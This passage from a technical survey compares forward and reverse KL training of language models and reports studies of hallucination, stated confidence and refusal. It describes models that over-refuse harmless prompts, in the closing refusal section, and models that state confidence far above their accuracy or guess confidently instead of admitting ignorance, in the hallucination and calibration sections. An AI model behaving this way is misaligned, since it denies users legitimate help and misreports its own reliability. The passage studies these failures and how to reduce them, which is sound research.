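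However, truncation isn't equivalent to training with reverse KL. As the adjustments grew stronger, reverse KL to GPT-J tended to rise, because the model's entropy fell by more than the average surprisal of its text under GPT-J. Across all settings, lower reverse KL still correlated with higher MAUVE scores (rank correlations of −0.73 to −0.80), and did so more strongly than lower forward cross-entropy (−0.41 to −0.55). The study used no human raters and didn't check whether the text was true, so it is evidence about coherence rather than factual accuracy. Truncation also can't remove a falsehood made of likely tokens. If a model gives each of ten dates a 10% chance, a 90% nucleus removes only one of them.

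### Reference texts with unsupported facts

Some invented content comes from the demonstrations. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, read 300 examples from Gigaword, a dataset for training models to write headlines from news text. In 35% of them, the headline contained a fact missing from the text. In one, the headline had Microsoft releasing software on "Thursday", but no day appeared in the text. A model that learns to write such headlines has to guess such details.

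A trained model's average loss was 34.3 on headlines with unsupported facts and 20.5 on the others. More than 80% of headlines with a loss above 40 contained unsupported facts. Kang and Hashimoto therefore train a model on all the data at first, then skip the examples with the highest losses. They motivate this method, loss truncation, with a bound on total variation. If training drops a fraction c of the data, the squared total variation distance is at most half the forward KL to the remaining data, plus 2c + c². In the headline experiment c was 0.6, which makes the last two terms 1.56. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in that experiment, and the evidence for the method is its results.

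Raters judged how much of each headline's information appeared in the article. Ordinary sampling scored 2.96, human headlines 3.63, and loss truncation 3.79 when headlines came only from the most likely tenth of the model's samples. Ordinary models restricted to the same entropy by top-k or nucleus sampling scored 3.29 and 3.42, so reduced variety doesn't explain the whole gain. But the extra selection step cut a diversity score from 0.88 to 0.12. Dropping surprising examples, as loss truncation does, also works only when surprise is a sign of error. TaiLr, which discounts surprising tokens, has the same limitation.

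### Copying confidence without knowledge

The "Thursday" headline fits Gao's argument that a model imitating a better-informed demonstrator learns to make up what it can't know. Two 2024 experiments tested how this happens in fine-tuning.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model learns one "blind guess" for all the questions it can't answer. This guess is the distribution of answers with the lowest average loss over the unfamiliar training examples. Under cross-entropy, it is the average of those examples' answers, just as the forward-KL model averages the demonstrator's answers to two prompts it can't tell apart.

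Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for questions familiar to the model, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. On new questions, the model's predictions moved towards half B and half C as the questions became less familiar. When the training answers were spread evenly for both kinds of question, the predictions moved towards an even split across all four letters instead.

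In a second test, Kang and colleagues used open trivia questions. A model trained on correct answers to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model instead wrote "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. When they attached the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen training questions, the model wrote it about as often for familiar questions as for unfamiliar ones.

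The pattern also appeared under reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options lost 1.75 on average. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when it lost nothing. In both kinds of training, how the developer treated unfamiliar examples determined the model's default answer.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that learning new facts can also make a model worse at recalling facts it already knew. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, short factual questions many times, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts.

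The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes over the data, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, when the model had memorised everything, they did clear harm. A simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

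Accuracy is in percentage points, and both bracketed quantities are fractions of the whole training set. The damage was greatest when every training fact was unknown. In that case, overall accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stop to 25.8% after 50 passes, and accuracy on questions the base model had answered reliably fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

The blind-guess account doesn't explain that last drop, since the base model could already answer those questions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats the drop as forgetting. It uses one set of questions to measure how well a model learns new facts and another to measure how well it keeps old ones.

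In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) change the training answers instead and keep the divergence the same. In their most effective method, a program rewrites each answer to keep only the claims that the base model can recall consistently, which changes what the demonstrator appears to know. Fine-tuning Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B on these answers reduced false claims and largely preserved general abilities.

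### Why a different divergence can't supply the fact

Take 365 people with different birthdays and a model that knows none of them. The model can't tell which date belongs to whom, so it gives the same distribution q over dates after every name. Each date is right for exactly one person, so the model's average accuracy is

(1/365) Σ q(d) = 1/365

The choice of divergence can change how the model guesses but not how often it is right, which is the same whether q is spread evenly or always gives 1 January.

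The choice of divergence can also change how often the model declines to guess, as in the earlier birthday example, but only if the demonstrator sometimes declines. If the demonstrator always gives a date, the model is trained to do the same under any divergence, and its guess is wrong 364 times in 365.

### Why well-fitted base models make errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, which has only been pretrained, will make some errors even if its training text has none. They use the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. They show that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. Anything that makes true and false statements hard to tell apart therefore also leads the model to generate false ones.

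For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, this leads to a bound that developers could estimate from the training data:

error rate ≥ (share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once) − (small corrections) − δ

Alan Turing's method uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data to estimate how often the next question will concern a fact that never appeared. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 365 possible dates and a billion training examples, the corrections to this lower bound come to about one percentage point.

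Forward KL enters the argument through δ, the gap between the total probability the model gives to outputs above the threshold and the total the demonstrator gives them. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is also the size of the slope of the cross-entropy when one scales the model's probabilities for all those outputs up or down together. If the model can make that adjustment, the slope is zero at a stationary point, and so δ is zero, much as in the proof that entropy equals the training loss.

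A model that looks up answers in a database and otherwise writes "I don't know" never hallucinates. This is consistent with the bound because the model's δ is large, meaning it fits the distribution of text badly. Errors therefore come from fitting that distribution well with limited data, and later training could in principle remove them.

Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages models from admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model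 is more than 90% likely to be right.

### Validity against breadth

A model can avoid errors by writing very little, so theorists have also asked how much of the correct output a learner can cover without making any. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) defines a language as any infinite set of strings, such as all the true statements in some format. An adversary picks one language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order. After each one, the learner has to output an unrevealed string from the same language.

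Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that if the list of candidate languages is countable, some learner makes only finitely many errors, even when no learner could work out which language the adversary picked. The learner does this by being cautious. Suppose the list has two languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. A learner that writes only even-length strings is never wrong, but it misses every odd-length string if the adversary picked the larger language. With longer lists, their method may restrict itself to an ever smaller part of the language.

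Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) show in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that some loss of this kind is usually unavoidable. Their learner sees random samples from the language and must eventually be able to produce all of its unseen strings and nothing else. This is impossible for most countable lists, however much data the learner gets. The proof covers next-token predictors and any other learner for which a program can determine which strings it can produce. If the learner also sees examples of invalid strings, it can succeed for every countable list. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after pretraining could provide such examples.

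Better results are possible when a learner doesn't have to cover the whole language. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, build on their earlier proof that one learner can eventually stop making errors and still cover half of any language in a countable list. They measure coverage along a ranking of the strings. Half is the most a learner can guarantee, since the adversary can reveal the other half first. If the learner must instead cover a fair share of every large region, leaving no big gaps, the share it can guarantee is zero for some lists. When strings have positions in two or more dimensions, as in the numerical representations that language models use, doing as well as possible on one language can require doing worse on another.

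Other results allow the learner to keep making errors. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) gives each string a deadline, with earlier deadlines for higher-ranked strings. For some lists, any learner that eventually stops making errors has a guaranteed on-time coverage of zero, whatever the deadlines. A learner whose errors continue but become ever rarer can cover half the strings on time if the deadlines grow faster than linearly with rank.

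However, allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, construct a list for which a learner can stop making errors, but no error rate lets it cover more than a vanishing share of the language. They also show that for every positive error rate, some list requires at least that rate. These lists are uncountable, so the result doesn't contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan's.

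All these learners are idealised, since most have unlimited computing power and none has to minimise a particular loss. The theorems therefore don't show that forward KL or any other divergence causes hallucination. They also define truth as membership of the language. *Innovation* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is any statement the source of the training documents could produce. A myth that people often repeat would count as a fact under that definition. Every softmax model would hallucinate unless truncated, because it gives every statement some probability.

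### Direct comparisons of forward and reverse KL

Forward KL has usually done better than reverse KL in experiments that compared their factual recall, although it is often blamed for hallucination. It is blamed because it spreads probability over text the teacher wouldn't write, and this is a good explanation of leakage.

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) built artificial facts from 25 random tables, each of which maps every pair of digits to a digit. Students from three model families learned 20 of the tables before distillation, and some teachers had learned all 25. Each question named a table and gave two four-digit numbers, so answering it took four separate lookups.

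Students distilled with reverse KL on their own text correctly answered an average of 13% of questions about the five new tables. This test is strict, since a student that got each lookup right 60% of the time, independently, would also score 13%. When the teacher instead knew a new way of combining familiar tables, students scored 79% on arrangements that neither they nor the teacher had trained on. Students learned new facts substantially better with forward KL, whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text.

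They found a similar split on real tasks. Distillation with reverse KL raised mathematics scores by 6.5 points but didn't improve answers about recent facts. This may be why Zhao and colleagues found reverse KL more accurate on mathematics, which depends more on using what a student has already learned.

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a larger gap on news that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model hadn't seen before. The model answered 38% of questions correctly after training with forward KL and 11% after training with reverse KL. On a tool-use task that it could already partly do, the scores were closer, at 66% and 56%. The reverse KL runs kept all other settings from the main forward KL experiments, which may have put reverse KL at a disadvantage. Still, the pattern fits reverse KL's weak correction of rare tokens, since the right answer to an unfamiliar question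 often starts with very little probability.

The effect of each divergence on factual recall also depends on how much training the student has already had. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 students with larger and equal-sized teachers. When students started from scratch, moderate use of forward KL to the teacher improved factual recall over ordinary next-token training, while reverse KL tended to reduce it. Neither direction matched ordinary training when students had already trained on 4 trillion tokens.

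He and colleagues trace this to the teacher's uncertainty. By that stage, students had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most certain of but only 5% of those it was least certain of. For the least certain facts, distillation pushed the student towards the right token only about half as strongly as training on the original text did. Ordinary training also minimises forward KL, so its advantage over forward-KL distillation comes from the demonstrator.

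These tests mainly measure how many facts a student can recall. A student that recalled fewer facts but answered "I don't know" more often would score badly, even if it made fewer false claims. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025) checked whether summaries stuck to their source articles, but it compared training with and without a teacher's probabilities, using forward KL in both cases. On one set of news articles, the teacher's probabilities raised a Llama 2 student's factual consistency score from 73.8 to 76.2, while a second measure of faithfulness fell from 91.2 to 89.7. None of these experiments changes only the direction of KL and counts the false claims in long answers.

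## Calibration and stated confidence

A false claim does less damage when the model indicates how likely the claim is to be wrong. As with hedging, the probability a model assigns to an answer can differ from the confidence it states, such as "Confidence: 0.8". The model learns to state its confidence by imitating what its demonstrator would write, so it might assign the answer "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and then write that it is 95% sure.

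### Measuring calibration

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence. They find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better on both measures.

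Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it always states a confidence of 1.0, its ECE and its Brier score are both 0.4. If it always states 0.6, its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.24. If it states 1.0 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, both are 0. ECE is the same in the last two cases, but the stated confidence helps a user find the mistakes only in the last one.

### What log loss guarantees

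A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose "yes" is right with probability r and the model gives it probability q. The expected log loss is

−r log q − (1−r) log(1−q)

and its derivative with respect to q is (q − r)/(q(1−q)). This is negative when q is below r and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at q = r. The expected Brier score is r(1−r) + (q−r)², which is also lowest there.

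In imitation, r is how often the demonstrator says "yes" across the prompts that the model treats alike. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 after a group of such prompts, but the demonstrator says "yes" after only 60% of them. Lowering the probability to 0.6 for that group would reduce the loss, so a model that can make this adjustment hasn't finished training. Cross-entropy training therefore calibrates a model to its demonstrator's behaviour, as far as the model can tell prompts apart. This guarantee covers only the training text, and a model that has memorised a small dataset can be badly calibrated on new prompts.

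A model calibrated to its demonstrator is calibrated to the truth only if the demonstrator's answers track the truth. If 80% of writers repeat a myth and 20% correct it, a perfectly trained model gives the myth a probability of 0.8. A demonstrator who knows more than the model does not distort the probabilities in this way. If the demonstrator always answers correctly, a model trained with forward KL gives each answer the probability that it is right, given what the model can distinguish.

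Reverse KL has no such guarantee. In the earlier example, the teacher says "yes" 99% of the time to one kind of question and 50% of the time to another, and the student can't tell the two equally common kinds apart. If "yes" is also right at those rates, the forward-KL student's 0.745 is the true frequency of "yes", while the reverse-KL student's 0.909 is too high. JS gives about 0.798, and any value from 0.5 to 0.99 minimizes TV.

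| | Probability of "yes" | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.99 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.375 |
| Forward-KL student | 0.745 | 0 | 0.190 | 0.568 |
| JS student | 0.798 | 0.053 | 0.193 | 0.576 |
| Reverse-KL student | 0.909 | 0.164 | 0.217 | 0.682 |

The forward-KL student's log loss is 0.193 higher than the teacher's because it can't separate the two kinds of question. The reverse-KL student's is another 0.114 higher because it is also miscalibrated.

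Reverse KL can also make a student underconfident. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of question, and "yes" is right 90% of the time for three of them and 0.1% of the time for the fourth. "Yes" is right 67.5% of the time overall, but the reverse-KL student gives it a probability of only 48%, because the 0.1% rate has very large negative log-odds.

### A teacher that has seen the answer

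Stated confidence raises a different problem, because the student learns to state the confidence its teacher would state. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, Salesforce, 2026) studies this in on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student given extra context that the student doesn't see. In the first of the two methods it tests, SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning), that context is a demonstration from the dataset. In the second, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), it is one of the student's attempts that passed a correctness check.

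In response to the prompt, the student writes an answer followed by a confidence between 0 and 1, and the teacher scores every token, including those of the number. Zhang and colleagues argue that a teacher given the solution assigns high probability to a number near 1, and that the student therefore learns to write such a number without having the evidence for it.

They support the argument with three propositions. First, the student can't work out the teacher's chance of success from the question alone, and its best estimate by squared error is its own success rate. Second, privileged context makes the teacher's answers less varied on average, which they say forces the student to become more certain. Third, developers choose contexts that help, so the teacher succeeds more often than the student. If the student solves half the problems and the teacher solves 95%, confidence that matches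 the teacher's success rate is 45 points too high for the student.

The second proposition doesn't imply overconfidence by itself. A student that minimises forward KL copies the average of the teacher's distributions over all the contexts, and that average is more spread out than the teacher's typical distribution. The third proposition concerns answers that the teacher would give, but in training the teacher rates confidence after the student has answered. A teacher that has seen the solution could recognise a wrong answer and give it a low confidence rating.

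Imitating even such an honest teacher would leave the student poorly calibrated, as a constructed example shows. Suppose the student is right 60% of the time but can't tell when. The teacher writes "1.0" after 99% of right answers and "0.0" after the other 1%, and does the reverse after wrong answers. The forward-KL student writes "1.0" about 60% of the time and "0.0" otherwise, regardless of whether its answer is right. Its average stated confidence matches its accuracy, but its ECE is 0.48. The reverse-KL student writes "1.0" about 71% of the time, so it is also overconfident on average. Neither student writes "0.6", which would be calibrated, because the teacher never writes it. If the teacher always writes "1.0", the student learns to do the same under any divergence.

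### Stated confidence rose, but the gap shrank

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on a tool-use task, in which the model must choose the right software function and fill in its inputs. The gap in the table is average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Training | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap |
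|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | None | 31.0 | 89.7 | 58.7 |
| | SDFT | 49.1 | 97.2 | 48.1 |
| | SDPO | 80.6 | 93.5 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | None | 64.7 | 97.1 | 32.4 |
| | SDFT | 67.6 | 99.6 | 32.0 |
| | SDPO | 66.2 | 97.3 | 31.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | None | 33.8 | 83.1 | 49.3 |
| | SDFT | 45.2 | 88.2 | 43.0 |
| | SDPO | 63.0 | 94.9 | 31.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | None | 54.4 | 91.1 | 36.7 |
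| | SDFT | 67.6 | 98.1 | 30.5 |
| | SDPO | 68.0 | 98.5 | 30.5 |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons with the untrained model, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank each time. SDFT also lowered ECE and the Brier score in all four of its comparisons. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that distillation made overconfidence worse and widened the gap.

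The models sometimes became worse at expressing less confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer received a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as failures. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this rate fell from 0.396 to 0.085 after SDFT because the model gave nearly every answer the same confidence. The rate also fell for Olmo 3 7B on chemistry, but it rose in the other two SDFT comparisons.

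The privileged teacher can't be the only cause of the overconfidence, because the models stated an average confidence of 83% to 97% before any distillation. Zhang and colleagues also trained both models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses no teacher. GRPO's ECE was close to SDPO's in three of the four comparisons (for Qwen3-8B on chemistry, for example, it was 0.169 with GRPO and 0.157 with SDPO). GRPO was worse in the fourth, Olmo 3 7B on chemistry, with an ECE of 0.353 against 0.286 for SDPO.

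The problem persisted in larger models. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, average stated confidence after SDFT stayed close to 1.0 while accuracy rose with size.

### Replacing the number

Zhang and colleagues fix this problem by changing the confidence the student learns to state. The student answers each question eight times, and a program checks how many answers are right. If six are right, the student's measured success rate is 0.75. The program then takes a fresh answer from the student and replaces its stated confidence with 0.75. It does the same in the solution shown to the teacher, where the original confidence is often 1.0. Training continues with the usual loss, so the student still learns from the teacher how to solve the problem. The program measures the success rate again as the student improves.

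| Model and task | Method | Accuracy with repair | Gap with repair | ECE without repair | ECE with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | SDFT | 50.0 | −11.8 | 0.486 | 0.266 |
| | SDPO | 80.3 | −3.3 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | SDFT | 70.6 | −0.7 | 0.321 | 0.228 |
| | SDPO | 70.9 | −5.7 | 0.298 | 0.133 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | SDFT | 44.8 | 8.1 | 0.429 | 0.176 |
| | SDPO | 64.0 | 22.7 | 0.286 | 0.241 |
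| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | SDFT | 72.1 | 17.0 | 0.304 | 0.177 |
| | SDPO | 67.6 | 11.0 | 0.314 | 0.180 |

The repair lowered ECE in every case and never reduced accuracy by more than 0.4 points. It made Qwen3-8B somewhat underconfident and left Olmo 3 7B overconfident. The gap alone understates miscalibration, because overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others. For Qwen3-8B with SDFT on tool use, the gap almost vanished, yet ECE was still 0.228.

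Reinforcement learning can also target calibration directly by subtracting a Brier penalty from the reward, as RLCR does. On chemistry, RLCR gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.143, about the same as the repaired SDPO model. But RLCR's accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 80.3% for repaired SDPO and 74.5% for GRPO without the penalty.

Some of the improvement carried over to a new task. After training on tool use, Qwen3-8B had an ECE on chemistry questions of 0.599 with ordinary SDFT and 0.358 with the repair. Further training on chemistry lowered these figures to 0.513 and 0.126. The repair also worked without a program to check answers. Counting how often the student agreed with an answer from the teacher gave an ECE of 0.271 on chemistry, almost the same as with the checker.

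The fix first tests what the student can do, then adds the statement of doubt that the teacher would not have written. It replaces the confidence score in both the student's text and the teacher's context at once, so the results don't show how much of the original overconfidence came from the teacher copying the "1.0" in its context.

### Forward or reverse KL?

Zhang and colleagues blame reverse KL for part of the overconfidence, because it pushes the student towards the teacher's few most likely outputs. They describe both SDFT and SDPO as minimising reverse KL, and their list of settings for SDPO names it explicitly. The direction is less certain for SDFT. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), which introduced the method, reports using reverse KL, but Zucchet and Linderman found that its code uses forward KL.

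Later papers also disagree about which divergence SDFT uses. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* analyses SDFT as reverse KL from the student to the teacher, while *iSDFT* (2026) gives the original objective as KL(teacher‖student), which is forward KL. Readers have to check the code behind a particular SDFT result to know which divergence produced it.

SDFT raised Qwen3-8B's stated confidence to 97% and above in the Salesforce runs. If those runs followed the released code, they used forward KL, so reverse KL isn't needed to explain the increase. If they used reverse KL, there is no forward-KL run to compare them with. Comparing SDFT with SDPO doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence, because the two methods also differ in the teacher's input. Stated confidence was higher after SDFT for Qwen3-8B but higher after SDPO for Olmo 3 7B.

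The closest experiment that varies the divergence is Zucchet and Linderman's self-distillation of Olmo 3 7B, which used chemistry questions from the same collection. It tracked entropy and accuracy but not stated confidence. Reverse KL made entropy collapse, which could plausibly make the model's answers and its stated confidence levels less varied, but nobody has reported measuring this.

### Comparing divergences with the same teacher

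Experiments without privileged context give clearer evidence about the probabilities a model assigns. In *Distilling What Matters*, Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) compared several losses for GPT-2 students on Dolly, a set of instructions with reference answers. They checked whether each token the student predicted matched the reference.

| Loss | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.67 | 0.22 |
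| Reverse KL | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Skewed reverse KL | 0.79 | 0.31 |

Accuracy was between 0.43 and 0.47 for every loss, so the differences in ECE come mainly from confidence. The model trained with forward KL had an average confidence of 0.67, which made it overconfident by at least 20 percentage points. Sengupta and colleagues attribute its lower ECE to underconfidence, but it was only less overconfident than the model trained with reverse KL.

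They also argue that ECE is a poor measure here because each prompt has only one reference answer and other continuations may be just as good. That is a fair objection to treating a mismatch as a mistake, but one reference per prompt is enough to test whether a model is calibrated to the people who wrote the answers. If a calibrated model gives its predicted tokens an average probability of 0.67, about 67% of them should match the references, even if many other tokens would have been acceptable.

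Forward KL's overconfidence is consistent with the entropy identity. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that a limited forward-KL student is too uncertain compared with its teacher on the training text. The GPT-2 experiments instead compare students with reference answers on new prompts, where a student can be overconfident because it copied its teacher's overconfidence or because it overfit.

Luong and colleagues found a larger difference in confidence between the two directions. But they compared confidence with ROUGE-L, not with how often the predictions were right, so their result doesn't show how well calibrated either student was.

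*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared forward and reverse KL using cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule. A 546-million-parameter student distilled from a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher had a cross-entropy on real text of 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. Cross-entropy depends on what a model has learned as well as on its calibration, so we can't attribute the whole difference of 0.28 to miscalibration. The comparison also favours forward KL, which trains the student on nearly the same quantity that the test measures.

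### Same divergence, different targets

Even forward KL can produce badly calibrated students if the training program alters the teacher's probabilities. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, students that learned from the teacher's full distribution were calibrated to the data, while those that learned only from the teacher's most likely token were calibrated to that token. A student trained the second way can accurately predict what its teacher would choose and still be overconfident about what people would write.

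*Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) found a milder version of the same problem. Storing a teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary takes a lot of space, so developers often keep only those of the most likely tokens. A 3-billion-parameter teacher was almost perfectly calibrated, but students trained on its top tokens with forward KL were strongly miscalibrated, and keeping fewer tokens made this worse. With fewer than 25, the students also had a higher loss than a model trained without a teacher.

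Suppose the tokens that the program keeps have 80% of the teacher's probability. If the student's distribution still covers the whole vocabulary, the forward KL over the kept tokens is lowest when the student puts all of its probability on them. A token to which the teacher gave 0.4 then gets 0.5 from the student. The student is overconfident, even though the same teacher and divergence would have produced calibrated probabilities with the full vocabulary.

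An overconfident teacher needs a different remedy. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher answering algebra questions had an average confidence of 74.5% but an accuracy of only 44.7%. The experimenters trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the right answer from the teacher's internal activity. The probe's average confidence was 52%, and its accuracy was 50.3%. A student trained on the probe's probabilities had an average confidence of 35.5% and an accuracy of 29.4%, so it was much less accurate than the teacher but better calibrated.

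These tests all use short answers or single tokens. A student agent that takes many steps can drift into situations its teacher would have avoided, where a confidence estimate that was accurate for the teacher tends to be too optimistic for the student. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that researchers have barely tested whether calibration carries over to smaller student agents.

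## Refusal and over-refusal

Nearly the same refusal fits thousands of different prompts. "I can't help with that" works for requests to forge a prescription or steal a password, whereas a helpful answer to one question is usually useless for another. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) steered four models into refusing almost everything. They counted the refusals by searching for 18 stock phrases, such as "I apologize" and "I cannot", and by using a language model as a judge. The two methods gave rates within about two percentage points of each other.

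Because refusals are alike, each one in the training data raises the probability of the same few tokens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked this effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model during fine-tuning on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. In the early and middle stages, the model gave refusals a probability of about 10% even after a question about how hurricanes form. A training step on one prompt changes the answer to another roughly in proportion to the similarity of the two prompts' gradients. The gradients of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful stayed highly similar throughout training.

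### When a model confuses harmful and harmless prompts

Suppose a demonstrator refuses harmful prompts 99% of the time and harmless ones 2% of the time, and the model can't tell the two kinds apart. If the model can only refuse or comply, then as before, forward KL averages the two refusal rates and reverse KL averages their log-odds.

| Harmful to harmless prompts | Forward KL refuses | Reverse KL refuses |
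|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| 1 to 9 | 11.7% | 4.6% |

The log-odds of refusal are 4.60 for harmful prompts and −3.89 for harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is slightly above zero, so a model trained with reverse KL refuses more than half the time. With nine harmless prompts to each harmful one, the harmless prompts dominate the average, and the model refuses less often than one trained with forward KL.

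Small changes in how often the demonstrator refuses matter more under reverse KL. If the demonstrator refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts, the reverse-KL refusal rate at equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts would drop from 58.7% to 9%, while the forward-KL rate would barely change. However, none of these models is good at refusing. The model in the table that refuses 4.6% of harmless prompts also refuses only 4.6% of harmful ones.

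### Why shared wording matters

The calculation above treats all help as one output. This is right if the model can't distinguish the intents behind two prompts but can still write the proper answer to each when it helps. Sometimes it can't write the proper answer to each. For example, two people might use the same words to ask how to open a lock, while a teacher's privileged context shows that one is a locksmith and the other a burglar. The teacher would help each of them differently, if it helped at all, but the student must use the same distribution over texts for both.

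Reverse KL then favours refusal because the same refusal suits both cases. Let w be the share of harmful prompts, and let C measure how much the teacher's helpful answers to the two kinds of prompt overlap, from 0 for no texts in common to 1 for identical distributions. (If a and b are those two distributions, C is the sum of a^w·b^(1−w).) The reverse-KL model divides its probability between refusing and helping in the proportion

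0.99^w × 0.02^(1−w) to C × 0.01^w × 0.98^(1−w)

| Harmful share w | Forward KL | Reverse KL, C = 1 | Reverse KL, C = 0.1 | Reverse KL, C = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | 58.7% | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 4.6% | 32.3% | 82.7% |

A model trained with forward KL refuses at the demonstrator's average rate, regardless of the overlap. Given mostly harmless prompts, a model trained with reverse KL could refuse less than half as often as one trained with forward KL, or seven times as often.

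It is hard to say which value of C is realistic, because two complete answers may share almost no text but both begin with "Sure" or "Here", and most training programs compare distributions one token at a time. The effect is also weaker if the teacher explains each refusal in detail, since its refusals are then less uniform. Reverse KL corrects rare tokens slowly, so a student that starts out complying with everything may stop training before it learns to refuse. It is therefore unclear from theory alone which divergence causes more over-refusal.

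### A direct test of the divergences

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, changed the divergence while keeping the data and training schedule the same. The student was a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, and the teacher was a frozen copy of it with extra instructions. For harmful prompts, the researchers instructed the teacher to refuse briefly. For harmless ones, they told it that the request was safe and that it must not refuse. The student wrote its own answers without these instructions, and the loss compared its next-token distribution with the teacher's at each position.

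The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on three sets of harmful prompts and the percentage of refusals on two sets of harmless ones. The harmless sets are XSTest, which contains questions that only sound dangerous, and WildBenign, where some requests have the elaborate framing of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training).

| Benchmark | Equal mixture of both KLs | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
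|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful answers | 4.42 | 1.08 | 2.83 |
| StrongReject, harmful answers | 18.96 | 14.48 | 15.23 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful answers | 22.88 | 19.93 | 22.58 |
| Average harmful answers | 15.42 | 11.83 | 13.55 |
| XSTest, refusals | 5.20 | 9.87 | 7.60 |
| WildBenign, refusals | 7.62 | 10.63 | 9.37 |
| Average over-refusal | 6.41 | 10.25 | 8.49 |

Forward KL gave the fewest harmful answers and the most over-refusal. The averages for harmful answers and over-refusal add up to almost the same total for every loss: 21.8 for the mixture, 22.1 for forward KL and 22.0 for reverse KL. The choice of loss seems to have changed how readily the student refused but not how well it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

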